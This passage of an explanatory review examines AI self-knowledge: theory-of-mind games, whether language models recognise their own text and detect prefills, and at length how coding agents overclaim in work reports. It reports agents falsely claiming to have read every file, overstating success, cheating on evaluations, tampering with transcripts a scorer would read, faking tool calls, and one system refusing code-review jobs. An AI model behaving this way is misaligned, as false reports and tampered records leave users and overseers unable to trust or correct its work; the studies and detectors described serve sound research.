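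The reasoning traces partly support this explanation. In one, DeepSeek-R1 correctly considers that other players could have moved a brick, but then decides that "we must assume that nothing else happened" because the story doesn't mention it, and passes. Traces that refer to the player as "I" generally went with better results than those that use "you", but only up to a point. Those with very many uses of "I" tended to repeat that the player knows. These are correlations, and another DeepSeek-R1 trace used "I" throughout and still reached the wrong answer.

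Ackerman also tried to make the stories harder by adding either events that changed nobody's beliefs or more changes in what a teammate knew or believed. For systems without reasoning, the extra events had little effect but the extra changes lowered scores, which suggests that these systems do track a teammate's beliefs. Systems with reasoning showed no such drop when the stories tested their own knowledge, so they may reach the right answer there in some other way.

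### Self-knowledge inferred from a story

The game doesn't require privileged access. Anyone who reads the prompt can work out that player A may be wrong about the box, and another language model could do so as well as the one playing. For Carruthers, this conclusion can still be self-knowledge, because he thinks people learn about their own beliefs by interpreting the same sort of evidence they use for others. The fact that A left the room is evidence of that sort.

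A monitor of the kind Nichols and Stich propose would do little to help a player realise that a belief may be out of date. It would turn "there is an apple in the box" into "I believe that there is an apple in the box", which is true whether or not C has moved the apple. The player has to reason about where the belief came from, and Nichols and Stich attribute that reasoning to mindreading. They and Carruthers should therefore both expect that someone who can reason this way about a teammate can also do so about themselves.

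The human players fit this expectation, but the language models without reasoning don't. Either the two tasks are less alike than they seem, for the reasons above, or these systems can model other players but don't apply that ability to the player called "you". With a reasoning trace, scores on the system's own knowledge are more closely related to the other scores, as we would expect if the trace helps a system treat its own player like the other players. Ackerman's results aren't yet enough to tell which explanation is right.

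The game also doesn't establish whether the "you" in the story is the system itself. The room and the apple aren't real, so the language model may treat player A as one more character. The coding agent is working with a real file, the refund code, which its owner may have changed. But it has to make the same inference, by noticing that it last read the file an hour ago and that someone else has had access since. It can then check by reading the file again.

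## Recognising its own past output

After three hours of work, the coding agent's transcript mixes its own commands and explanations with error messages, file contents and the shop owner's instructions. To report on the job, the agent has to tell which parts it wrote. Labels in the transcript normally show this. Several groups have tested whether language models can still recognise their own text when the labels are missing or wrong.

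### What counts as its own output

A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so it can access its past output only as text, which may be earlier messages in the same conversation, notes it saved in a previous session, or the output of another copy.

A text is a language model's own output if the same network, with the same weights, generated it. Researchers call such text on-policy. This doesn't depend on where the text appears or what it sounds like, which matters in some awkward cases.

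Many services let developers write the beginning of the system's reply, called a prefill, for the system to continue. The prefill appears in the system's turn even though the system didn't write it. Given the same preceding text, the network computes the same activations for a word whether it generated the word or a developer typed it. It can therefore detect a prefill only by how poorly the words fit what it would have written, and it can't detect one that matches exactly.

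Conversely, a reply in the voice of a pirate sounds nothing like the system's usual answers, but it is still the system's own output because the network generated every word.

Suppose the coding agent crashes and a fresh copy resumes from its log, as the Companions' logs were meant to allow. The log counts as the copy's own output because the weights are the same. The original agent would also have had only this text to tell it what it had done. If the company has switched to a different language model, the log is another model's output, but the new agent still has to tell the shop's owner about the half-finished refund code. Recognition tests address only who wrote a text, not who is responsible for the work.

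### Asking the system outright

The usual test removes the original conversation, so the system has to recognise its writing from the text alone. In *AwarenessBench*, for example, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a system a human-written text and a continuation the system generated, and ask which it more likely wrote. People were right every time in a pilot of this task, though they may also have remembered what they wrote.

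*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an influential early study, tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 system could pick out their own summaries of news articles from pairs. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. All three did best when the other summary was by a person. The weaker systems often chose by position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, Llama 2 changed which summary it picked 89% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

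Recognising their own summaries was harder for the models when they were shown one summary at a time instead of a pair. When asked whether it had written a summary, GPT-4 almost always answered no, even for its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 picked their own from a pair over 90% of the time. The summaries therefore contained enough clues to identify which model wrote them, but an ordinary classifier could learn the same clues without any information about itself. So Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same language model wrote and judged the text.

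The researchers mainly wanted to know whether language models favour their own output, because developers often use these models to grade other systems' answers. The better a system recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

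Some apparent self-recognition may come from differences in text length. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that the model's texts were usually longer than the alternatives. After they trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from a person's, but mostly not from another AI's. The version without post-training could not distinguish its own writing even from a person's. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the model learned during post-training what its own output is like, but it may have learned only what chat assistants in general sound like.

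*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could recognise their own writing among texts written only by AIs. Ten systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each system then judged all the texts, first saying whether it was the author and then choosing the author from a list of the ten. Accuracy on the second task was between 10 and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Only four or five systems ever named themselves as the author. GPT and Claude systems had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones.

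Most systems nearly always answered "no" to the yes-or-no question. Average accuracy was 82% for short texts and 72% for long ones, below the 90% that a system would get by always answering "no". This comparison alone is weak evidence of failure. A system that claimed 80 of its own 100 texts and 180 of the other 900 would clearly have some ability to recognise its writing, yet its accuracy would be only 80%. The F1 score is a better measure because it combines the share of its own texts that a system claims with the share of its claims that are right. The hypothetical system would score 0.44, while all ten real systems scored below 0.3. Always answering "yes" would score 0.18.

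Some of the systems' reasoning traces show that their answers depended on more than whether they recognised the text. GPT-5 decided against claiming one text because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". When choosing the author from a list, it dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of a system that OpenAI hadn't released. Systems also tended to credit good writing to GPT or Claude. Bai and colleagues add that companies may have trained their systems not to claim authorship, to avoid the appearance of self-consciousness.

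### Who supplied the word

A system may also need to know where something in the current conversation came from. If it suggested a delivery date and later treats the date as the user's, it will give its own guess too much authority. The human version of this ability is knowing whether one perceived something or imagined it, which psychologists call reality monitoring.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open systems from the Gemma 3 and Llama families on a memory task adapted from one used with people. Sometimes the system received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. At other times it received one word and had to make up the second. In both cases the second word appeared in the system's own turn, so the formatting didn't reveal the source. The system then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had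 made it up, and how confident it was.

In the "Single-Turn" condition, the system did all of this in one reply. In "Trial-Chain", it spread the same steps over several consecutive messages. In "Episodic-Chain", it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about their sources, and in half of the sessions it was told after each answer whether it was right.

All six systems identified their own words perfectly in the first two conditions. They did worse on words supplied to them, and one system fell to 48% in Trial-Chain. Many of these errors began when the system miscopied the supplied word as a different one, which makes the question about the word's source hard to answer sensibly.

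The pattern reversed in Episodic-Chain. Without feedback, the systems correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. The gap mostly reflects a tendency to answer "external", because the average of the two figures is 57%, close to guessing. One Gemma system attributed all its own words to the outside source in 376 of 400 sessions. Feedback brought both figures to about 57%, so it removed the overall bias without making the answers more accurate on average. Llama-3.3-70B was the main exception and could separate the two sources fairly well. The systems' confidence did not predict whether an individual answer was right.

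People also often believe they saw a word they only imagined. But a language model doesn't have to remember the word, because it can look up the user's earlier message in its context window. Ranjan and colleagues left the window at the software's default length, so the earliest pairs may have dropped out of it during the longest sessions. If the pairs were still in the window, the systems had the answer available and failed to use it.

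### More certain when reading its own text

Other researchers skip the question and measure how the network processes a text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, use entropy, which measures how uncertain a network is about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over all possible tokens, *p* is the probability of each, and the unit is the nat. If the network gives "cup" a probability of 90% and "mug" 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69, and if it gives one of them 100%, the entropy is 0.

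Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by itself and by four other language models. Its entropy was clearly lower on its own answers. Llama's answers might have been easier for any model to predict, so G. and Lindsey had all five models read each other's answers. Each had its lowest entropy on its own text. The gap was largest when the text was in the model's turn, but Llama also showed a gap when the text was in the user's turn or had no chat formatting.

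The effect grows with model size, from essentially absent in language models with about 2 billion weights to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It also depends on post-training, since Llama showed no such gap before it. OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion weights, has published versions from several stages of training. The effect appeared after training on example answers, but only for text in the model's own turn. It spread to other positions after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and grew further after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The first two stages use a fixed set of answers, so a model apparently doesn't need to train on its own fresh output to acquire the effect.

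Part of the explanation is how surprising each token is. The surprise *S* of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave it in advance. In the example, "cup" has a surprise of 0.11 nats and "mug" 2.30. If the network picks the word itself, the average surprise is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33, which equals the entropy. Another author will tend to use more words to which the network gave a low probability.

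To see what surprise does, G. and Lindsey added a single token to a text, varied how expected it was, and measured the entropy of the network's next prediction, *H*′. The change roughly followed a straight line:

(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

A token that was more surprising than expected made the network less certain about what came next. The slope of this relationship, *a*, was similar before and after post-training. But *β*, the change in uncertainty after a token exactly as surprising as expected, was near zero on web text and strongly negative in a chat, so in a chat the network grows more certain even when no token is unusually surprising. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the pattern for high surprise, the network's uncertainty (entropy) rose, which shows that it uses this signal.

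The network processes its own text differently, but this is recognition only in a weak sense, because a text can be predictable for reasons other than who wrote it. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also has very low entropy on famous passages it has memorised, yet it correctly classifies them as text it did not write.

### Detecting a prefill

The system can sometimes report a prefill, but doesn't seem to use the surprise signal to do so. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. After post-training, Llama repeatedly picked the same few foods, which suggests that it chooses a topic before writing the first word. When the researchers prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", Llama's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the user had asked about haggis.

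They then told Llama to answer such questions and afterwards state whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. It reliably detected short prefills in five of the eight subject areas. To find out how, they waited until the answer was complete and replaced the activations stored at the user's question with those from "Describe haggis". Llama then almost always stopped reporting a prefill. The reverse edit made it report prefills that hadn't happened. Because these edits were made after the answer was complete, Llama must have checked for a prefill afterwards, by comparing the answer with information stored at the question.

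The researchers split the effect of the edit into a part along the directions that carry entropy and surprise, and a remainder. The first part didn't change the network's judgment, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. So the signal that makes the network more certain on its own text doesn't affect this judgment.

G. and Lindsey describe the stored information as an intention. But the edit also makes it look as if the user had asked about haggis, so Llama may partly be checking whether the answer fits the question. It must be doing more than that, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", and Llama still flagged it before the edit.

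In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether changing Claude Opus 4.1's activations affects whether it accepts a word as its own. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked about the word, Claude usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test with the same question, but added activations associated with "bread" while Claude processed the sentence. Claude apologised less often, and in some cases claimed that it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. Adding activations for a random other word had no comparable effect, and neither did adding those for "bread" only after the prefill.

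Claude's answer therefore depended on its activations before the reply, which weren't visible in the transcript. But the answer was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word. Like the split-brain patient who explained his walk by saying he was going to get a Coke, Claude gave a plausible intention for something it hadn't decided to do.

Newer systems can detect longer prefills without such edits. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected harmless questions, such as whether a system prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those on which it always gave the same answer. They inserted text that argued for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. With the most helpful instructions, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

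It also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the prefill. Across systems, detecting a prefill and resisting it were almost unrelated. Rewriting a prefill in another model's style mainly affected detection, while reversing the preference mainly affected resistance. A system that returns to its usual view may therefore just disagree with the text, without detecting the prefill. When simply asked for a continuation, systems almost never mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier message.

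### Disowning its own pirate

A prefill is text in the system's turn that the system did not write, so a system can reject it because it doesn't sound like its usual writing. That strategy should fail on text that the system wrote in an unusual voice. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested this by asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to summarise 30 news articles as a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and 19 other characters.

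When Llama answered as its usual self, the Assistant, it put the probability that it had written its ordinary summaries at about 0.85, and the probability for human-written ones near zero. It had also written summaries as a librarian and as a pirate, and it gave these 0.89 and 0.05. It even claimed summaries written by the version of Llama without post-training and by other chat models. Llama was evidently judging whether the Assistant would write such a text, not whether its own network had written it.

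Changing the character that did the judging changed the answers. As a pirate, Llama claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. For distinctive characters like these, the best predictor of the answers was

*H*(Assistant) − *H*(judge)

which is how much more uncertain Llama is when it reads the text as the Assistant than when it reads it as the character judging it. The pirate tends to claim a text that it finds easier to predict than the Assistant does. G. tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place, and none worked as well overall. This fits the idea that the Assistant serves as a standard of comparison, since post-training mainly shapes that character. The evidence is a correlation in a single language model, and G. calls the proposed explanation speculative.

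### Why a system can fail when asked

Bai and colleagues found almost no recognition in ten leading systems, while G. and Lindsey found it in every large model they compared. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things.

An entropy difference is an average over many tokens and texts, so it can be reliable even if many individual texts are ambiguous, whereas a system that has to answer "yes" or "no" must judge each text separately. Its answer also depends on its caution about claiming authorship, its beliefs about who writes well and, if it has to pick from a list, whether it knows its own name. Nor can it easily rely on a general "assistant" style, because an AI wrote every text in *Know Thyself?*.

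A system can also have a useful signal and not use it in its answer. Ackerman and Panickssery measured perplexity, which is low when a network predicts a text well on average. Perplexity was lower for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own texts than for human ones in all four of their collections. Llama's answers had little relation to perplexity, and in most cases would have been more accurate if they had followed it. The researchers also found a direction in Llama's activations that controlled the answer. By shifting the activations along this direction, they could make Llama claim or deny having written essentially every text, regardless of who wrote it.

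Entropy signals can still influence some answers about authorship, even though they had no effect on the verdict about prefills. In G.'s experiments with the larger Llama, steering along an entropy direction before a human-written summary raised the probability that Llama claimed to have written it from 0.16 to 0.71. Models therefore seem to use different evidence to judge authorship in different tasks.

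AI systems' answers about whether they produced a given output are hard to trust in real work. Wang and colleagues asked systems whether they had produced logs of programming jobs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to say yes if the job had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful logs. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes based its answer on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added. If the coding agent resumes from a log in which an earlier copy broke the refund code, it may well conclude that another system did it, though the log still shows that the code is broken.

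## Reporting what it has done

When the coding agent stops, the shop's owner is unlikely to read three hours of commands and error messages. They will read the work report, the agent's account of what it did and established. Suppose the agent reports that all the payment code uses the new library and that it has run the refund tests, but the transcript shows that it undid half of its change to the refund code and never ran those tests.

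This agent has overclaimed, meaning that it reported work or completion that its own transcript contradicts. Overclaiming is different from failing at the task. If the agent had written that the refund code was unfinished because it lacked a password, it would have failed the task but reported accurately. Overclaiming is also different from a hallucination about the world, such as saying that the new library supports a currency it doesn't support. The owner would have to check the library's documentation to catch that mistake, but could catch an overclaim by checking the agent's own records. An overclaim need not be a lie, either. The agent lies only if it has information that its statement is false and makes the statement anyway to mislead, which a transcript can rarely establish.

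Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, give a formal definition that leaves intent out. Let *x* be the user's instruction, *τ* the record of the run and *R* the final report. Then *e*(*x*, *τ*) is 1 if the record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and *r*(*x*, *R*) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that it did. Otherwise each is 0. The report is unfaithful when

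*e*(*x*, *τ*) < *r*(*x*, *R*)

| | Report claims completion | Report doesn't claim completion |
|---|---|---|
| Record supports completion | Accurate | Too modest |
| Record doesn't support completion | Unfaithful | Accurate account of a failure |

If an agent can't open a file and correctly guesses its contents, a report that hides the guess is unfaithful, but a report disclosing that the agent used another source instead is faithful. Because this definition rates each task as a whole, it doesn't separately identify reports that are right about the task but wrong about a detail. Other researchers judge individual claims, and some count a claim as unfaithful only if the record contradicts it, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

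### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents report on long but feasible jobs. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five jobs: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on 519 documents. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain how they had scoped their review. Eight proprietary systems ran in their companies' own command-line programs, and four open ones ran in Claude Code. The researchers ran each job 20 times per system. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

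A program then determined which files each agent had seen. It counted a file as "touched" if at least one line found in no other file had reached the agent through a tool call. This criterion is lenient, since an agent that sees one line of a long file gets credit for the whole file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). The material fitted into the context window of every proprietary system, so lack of space doesn't explain why those systems missed files.

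For these 774 runs, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of files it had missed.

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| It admitted that it hadn't covered everything | 152 | 19.6% |
| It didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It falsely claimed full coverage | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had seen the contents of only 136. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, once accurately told the user that 113 unread proofs were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

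The false claims are stronger evidence than the omissions, because a sensible reviewer may search a large collection for risky patterns instead of opening every file, and may think it enough to list the areas covered. However, the lenient criterion misses a lot of shallow reading. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs but saw only 57% of their lines, and this counts as a complete review.

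The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and 1.8% of the rest. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

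These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers developed the jobs largely by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Work reports in real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from ordinary use. They randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who agreed to share them, and checked 435 work reports against the records of the preceding work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained more than one. Their standard is broader than OverclaimBench's because it also counts claims that go beyond what the record establishes, even if nothing in the record contradicts them.

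To see what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, the researchers separately collected 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. A few claims belong to more than one kind.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the code to the wrong repository |
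| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without having isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new version was running well, based on a check of the old one |

Users notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong count, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the false claims that users don't challenge than of those they do.

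In one case, a user's program kept reporting that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables, and said that this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged, and found that it threw away every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. When the agent said the tables would exist, it had changed the code but had no evidence that the change worked.

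On average, users needed another 4.3 turns to deal with such a problem, and the agent spent 12.71 logged minutes responding or running tools. The medians were 3 turns and 5.57 minutes. These figures include finishing or repairing the work, so an accurate report would have saved only part of this time and effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

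To find the admitted claims, Yang and colleagues started from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. It found 16,118 episodes, of which 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. That percentage is a share of the episodes, not of all the agents' reports, and it leaves out every false report that no developer challenged.

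Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as episodes of all kinds became less frequent. But the growth was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line programs. Inaccurate self-reporting is more common in command-line sessions, which made up more of the data in later months, so some of the growth may come from a change in how people use agents.

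Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, identified 6,623 descriptions of failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, and 10.3% of these descriptions were about an agent misreporting its own actions. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure. Participants generally expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice, and misreported actions were among those they rated as both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so the exact position of misreported actions on these two scales is uncertain.

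When an agent misrepresents something, users often respond by checking its work themselves. One participant, whose agent had made changes outside the task, now reviews every change "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

### Why reports are wrong when the record is available

One explanation is that training rewards apparent success. During post-training, a grader scores the agent's attempts and may be unable to distinguish a finished job from a convincing report of one, so admitting a gap could lower the score. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt observes that current systems oversell their work mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as saying that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". This pattern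 makes sense if rewards are responsible, because harder tasks take more work to finish but no more work to report as finished.

Smyth and colleagues add another possibility. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, training would not have distinguished doing the work from reporting it. An agent could then have learned to aim at reporting that the work was complete, and the difference would appear only when the work became tedious. They didn't test either explanation.

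The direction of the errors gives some support to both. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If the agents had merely lost track of their work, we would expect some to report finished work as unfinished, although nine errors is a small sample.

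OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 system to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training systems on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 systems in OverclaimBench came out after this change but still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps what a system learns from impossible tasks doesn't carry over to tedious ones, or perhaps rewards aren't the whole cause.

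Pressure from the user can make reports less accurate. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent was told that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. It understood the defect but overstated how much of the work was complete. Agents also misreported their work in OverclaimBench, where the prompts contained no such pressure.

Another explanation is that agents write the report without consulting the record, and may rely instead on their plan or on what such a job usually involves. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared what agents planned and reported with what they did. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, which is not in itself a fault in a summary. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report reverted to the plan.

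Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a defective proof to approve. In some runs, the model approved it, restating the faulty step in its correct form and saying that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. In these runs, the model seems to have described the proof it expected rather than the one in the file.

Xu and colleagues tested whether agents report their work more faithfully after reviewing the record. They used tasks from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), in which a tool is broken or a file is missing. In these tasks, agents often guess or use another source without telling the user. When a probe on the agent's activations indicated a high risk of a false report, the software interrupted the agent and prompted it to check whether its evidence supported its claims. The table shows how often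 the reports were unfaithful.

| Instructions to the agent | Qwen3-8B | With review | Gemma3-12B | With review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't give up!" | 80.9% | 19.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Report limitations truthfully | 33.1% | 9.8% | 37.7% | 14.0% |

Evidently, the agents could often correct their reports using information they already had. But the request for a review also told them to disclose what they hadn't been able to do, and an instruction to report limitations removed much of the problem without any review. So the agents may have failed to check the record or may not have treated disclosure as part of the job. The experiment also doesn't show how much the probe contributed, because the researchers didn't compare reviews prompted by the probe with reviews at random moments.

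The third explanation applies when an agent delegates part of the work to subagents. The lead agent may receive only a summary of what a subagent did, and if the summary is false, the lead agent may have nothing else in its context window that contradicts it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a lead agent that received quoted website text from another agent and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages. In a small check of ten claimed fixes in a working multi-agent system, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) found that 40% of the claimed code fixes failed verification. Another agent that relies on such a claim may skip its own precautions.

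Subagents can't be the main cause of the false reports in OverclaimBench, because Claude Opus 5 and the GPT systems never used them in the main experiment. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six systems, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of these with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage without improving honesty. Misleading reports still fell overall, from 46% to about 31% of all reviews. The reviews that remained incomplete may also have been the harder ones, which would make the 80.7% and 93.8% figures hard to compare.

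### Checking reports against the record

A language model used to catch false reports can be misled by the same confident language that misleads a person. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on two collections of agent runs in which a program had checked whether the task was complete. It scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false claim of success a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The language model judges reached at most 0.65 on one collection and 0.54 on the other, while simple classifiers based on word counts reached 0.83 and 0.95. The classifiers needed labelled examples from the same kind of work, and Advani recommends using them to choose which runs to examine, not to give a final verdict.

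Yang and colleagues' detector, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to identify the claims in a report and check each against the preceding record for the kinds of mistakes they had found earlier. In a test on 2,356 claims, it did much better than the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | One-sentence request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
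| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 (both kinds of claim count equally) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected this error, which the simpler method missed. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

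The gap between these scores and Advani's doesn't mean that language models have become reliable judges of success. Yang and colleagues' annotators used the same records that FaithDetector read to decide which claims were unfaithful, whereas Advani compared claims with the final state of the environment, which a transcript may not fully reveal.

The probe that Xu and colleagues used for their interruptions can flag a likely unfaithful report before the agent writes it. On three small open systems it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, while the best language model judge reached 0.83 to 0.84. The choice of tasks may explain part of the probe's score. All the unfaithful reports came from impossible tasks, while 63% of the faithful ones came from tasks that the agent completed. A detector that recognised impossible tasks perfectly, but guessed which of them would end in an unfaithful report, would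 score about 0.82. The probe does better, so the activations probably contain some information about the coming report as well as about the failed task. The researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the reports changed, so we don't know whether the agent uses this information.

Other tools make the evidence easier to check. *LEDGER* (2026) turns a session into a graph that connects each conclusion to the actions, files and checks behind it, so a reviewer can trace a claim back to its evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents should put this information in the report itself. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. The agent could have written that the test with the stand-in had passed but that it hadn't yet checked startup in the real program.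 Nobody has yet tested whether such reports lead users to make better decisions.

Developers can also use the record in training. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) provides tasks, including one on reporting test results, in which the easy way to look finished breaks a requirement that only the record reveals, so an agent can't earn the full reward just by writing a convincing report.

All of these methods assume the record is genuine. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, some of them expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried to tamper with the transcripts. Smyth and colleagues write that METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The shop's owner could place a test order and refund it, which would avoid relying on either the report or the transcript.

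## Knowing and stating what it can do

Before the coding agent starts on the payment library, the shop's owner may ask whether it can do the job. "Yes, I can" could mean at least three things:

- The agent has the tools and access it needs. For instance, it can edit the shop's files and run the tests, but it may lack the payment provider's password.
- The agent will probably succeed at this particular job.
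- The agent has usually succeeded at such jobs before.

The agent can check its tools and access directly, by reading its settings or trying a harmless command. A forecast of success is harder to check. A single failure doesn't refute an estimate of 70%, so researchers judge forecasts over many tasks. The agent can work out its past success rate just by counting, but only if its context window contains a record of its earlier jobs.

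### Facts about itself and what it knows

The Situational Awareness Dataset, by Rudolf Laine and colleagues (2024), was an early large test of what language models know about themselves. It has over 13,000 questions on topics such as which language model the system is and how it can affect the world. All 16 systems they tested did better than chance, but even the best did far worse than people on some parts. Facts about a system are hard to learn from ordinary text because most of it predates the system. That may be why GPT-5 treated "GPT-5" as the name of an unreleased system.

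*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether agents can tell when a task requires a tool and when they can rely on what they already know. Agents were worse at this when a tool was available but unnecessary. An ordinary success rate does not reflect this mistake, because an agent that looks up something it could have recalled still gets the right answer.

Many later studies of whether models can tell if they know a fact build on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022). They trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The models did this well, but their estimates were less accurate on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on.

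In the AwarenessBench tests of Li and colleagues, the system instead says yes or no to whether it can answer a question correctly, in a separate turn from its answer. The researchers count this as accurate if it matches whether the answer is right. A system that gets 95% of the questions right can score 95% by always saying "yes", so the score means little unless we compare it with the success rate.

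### Calibration and ranking

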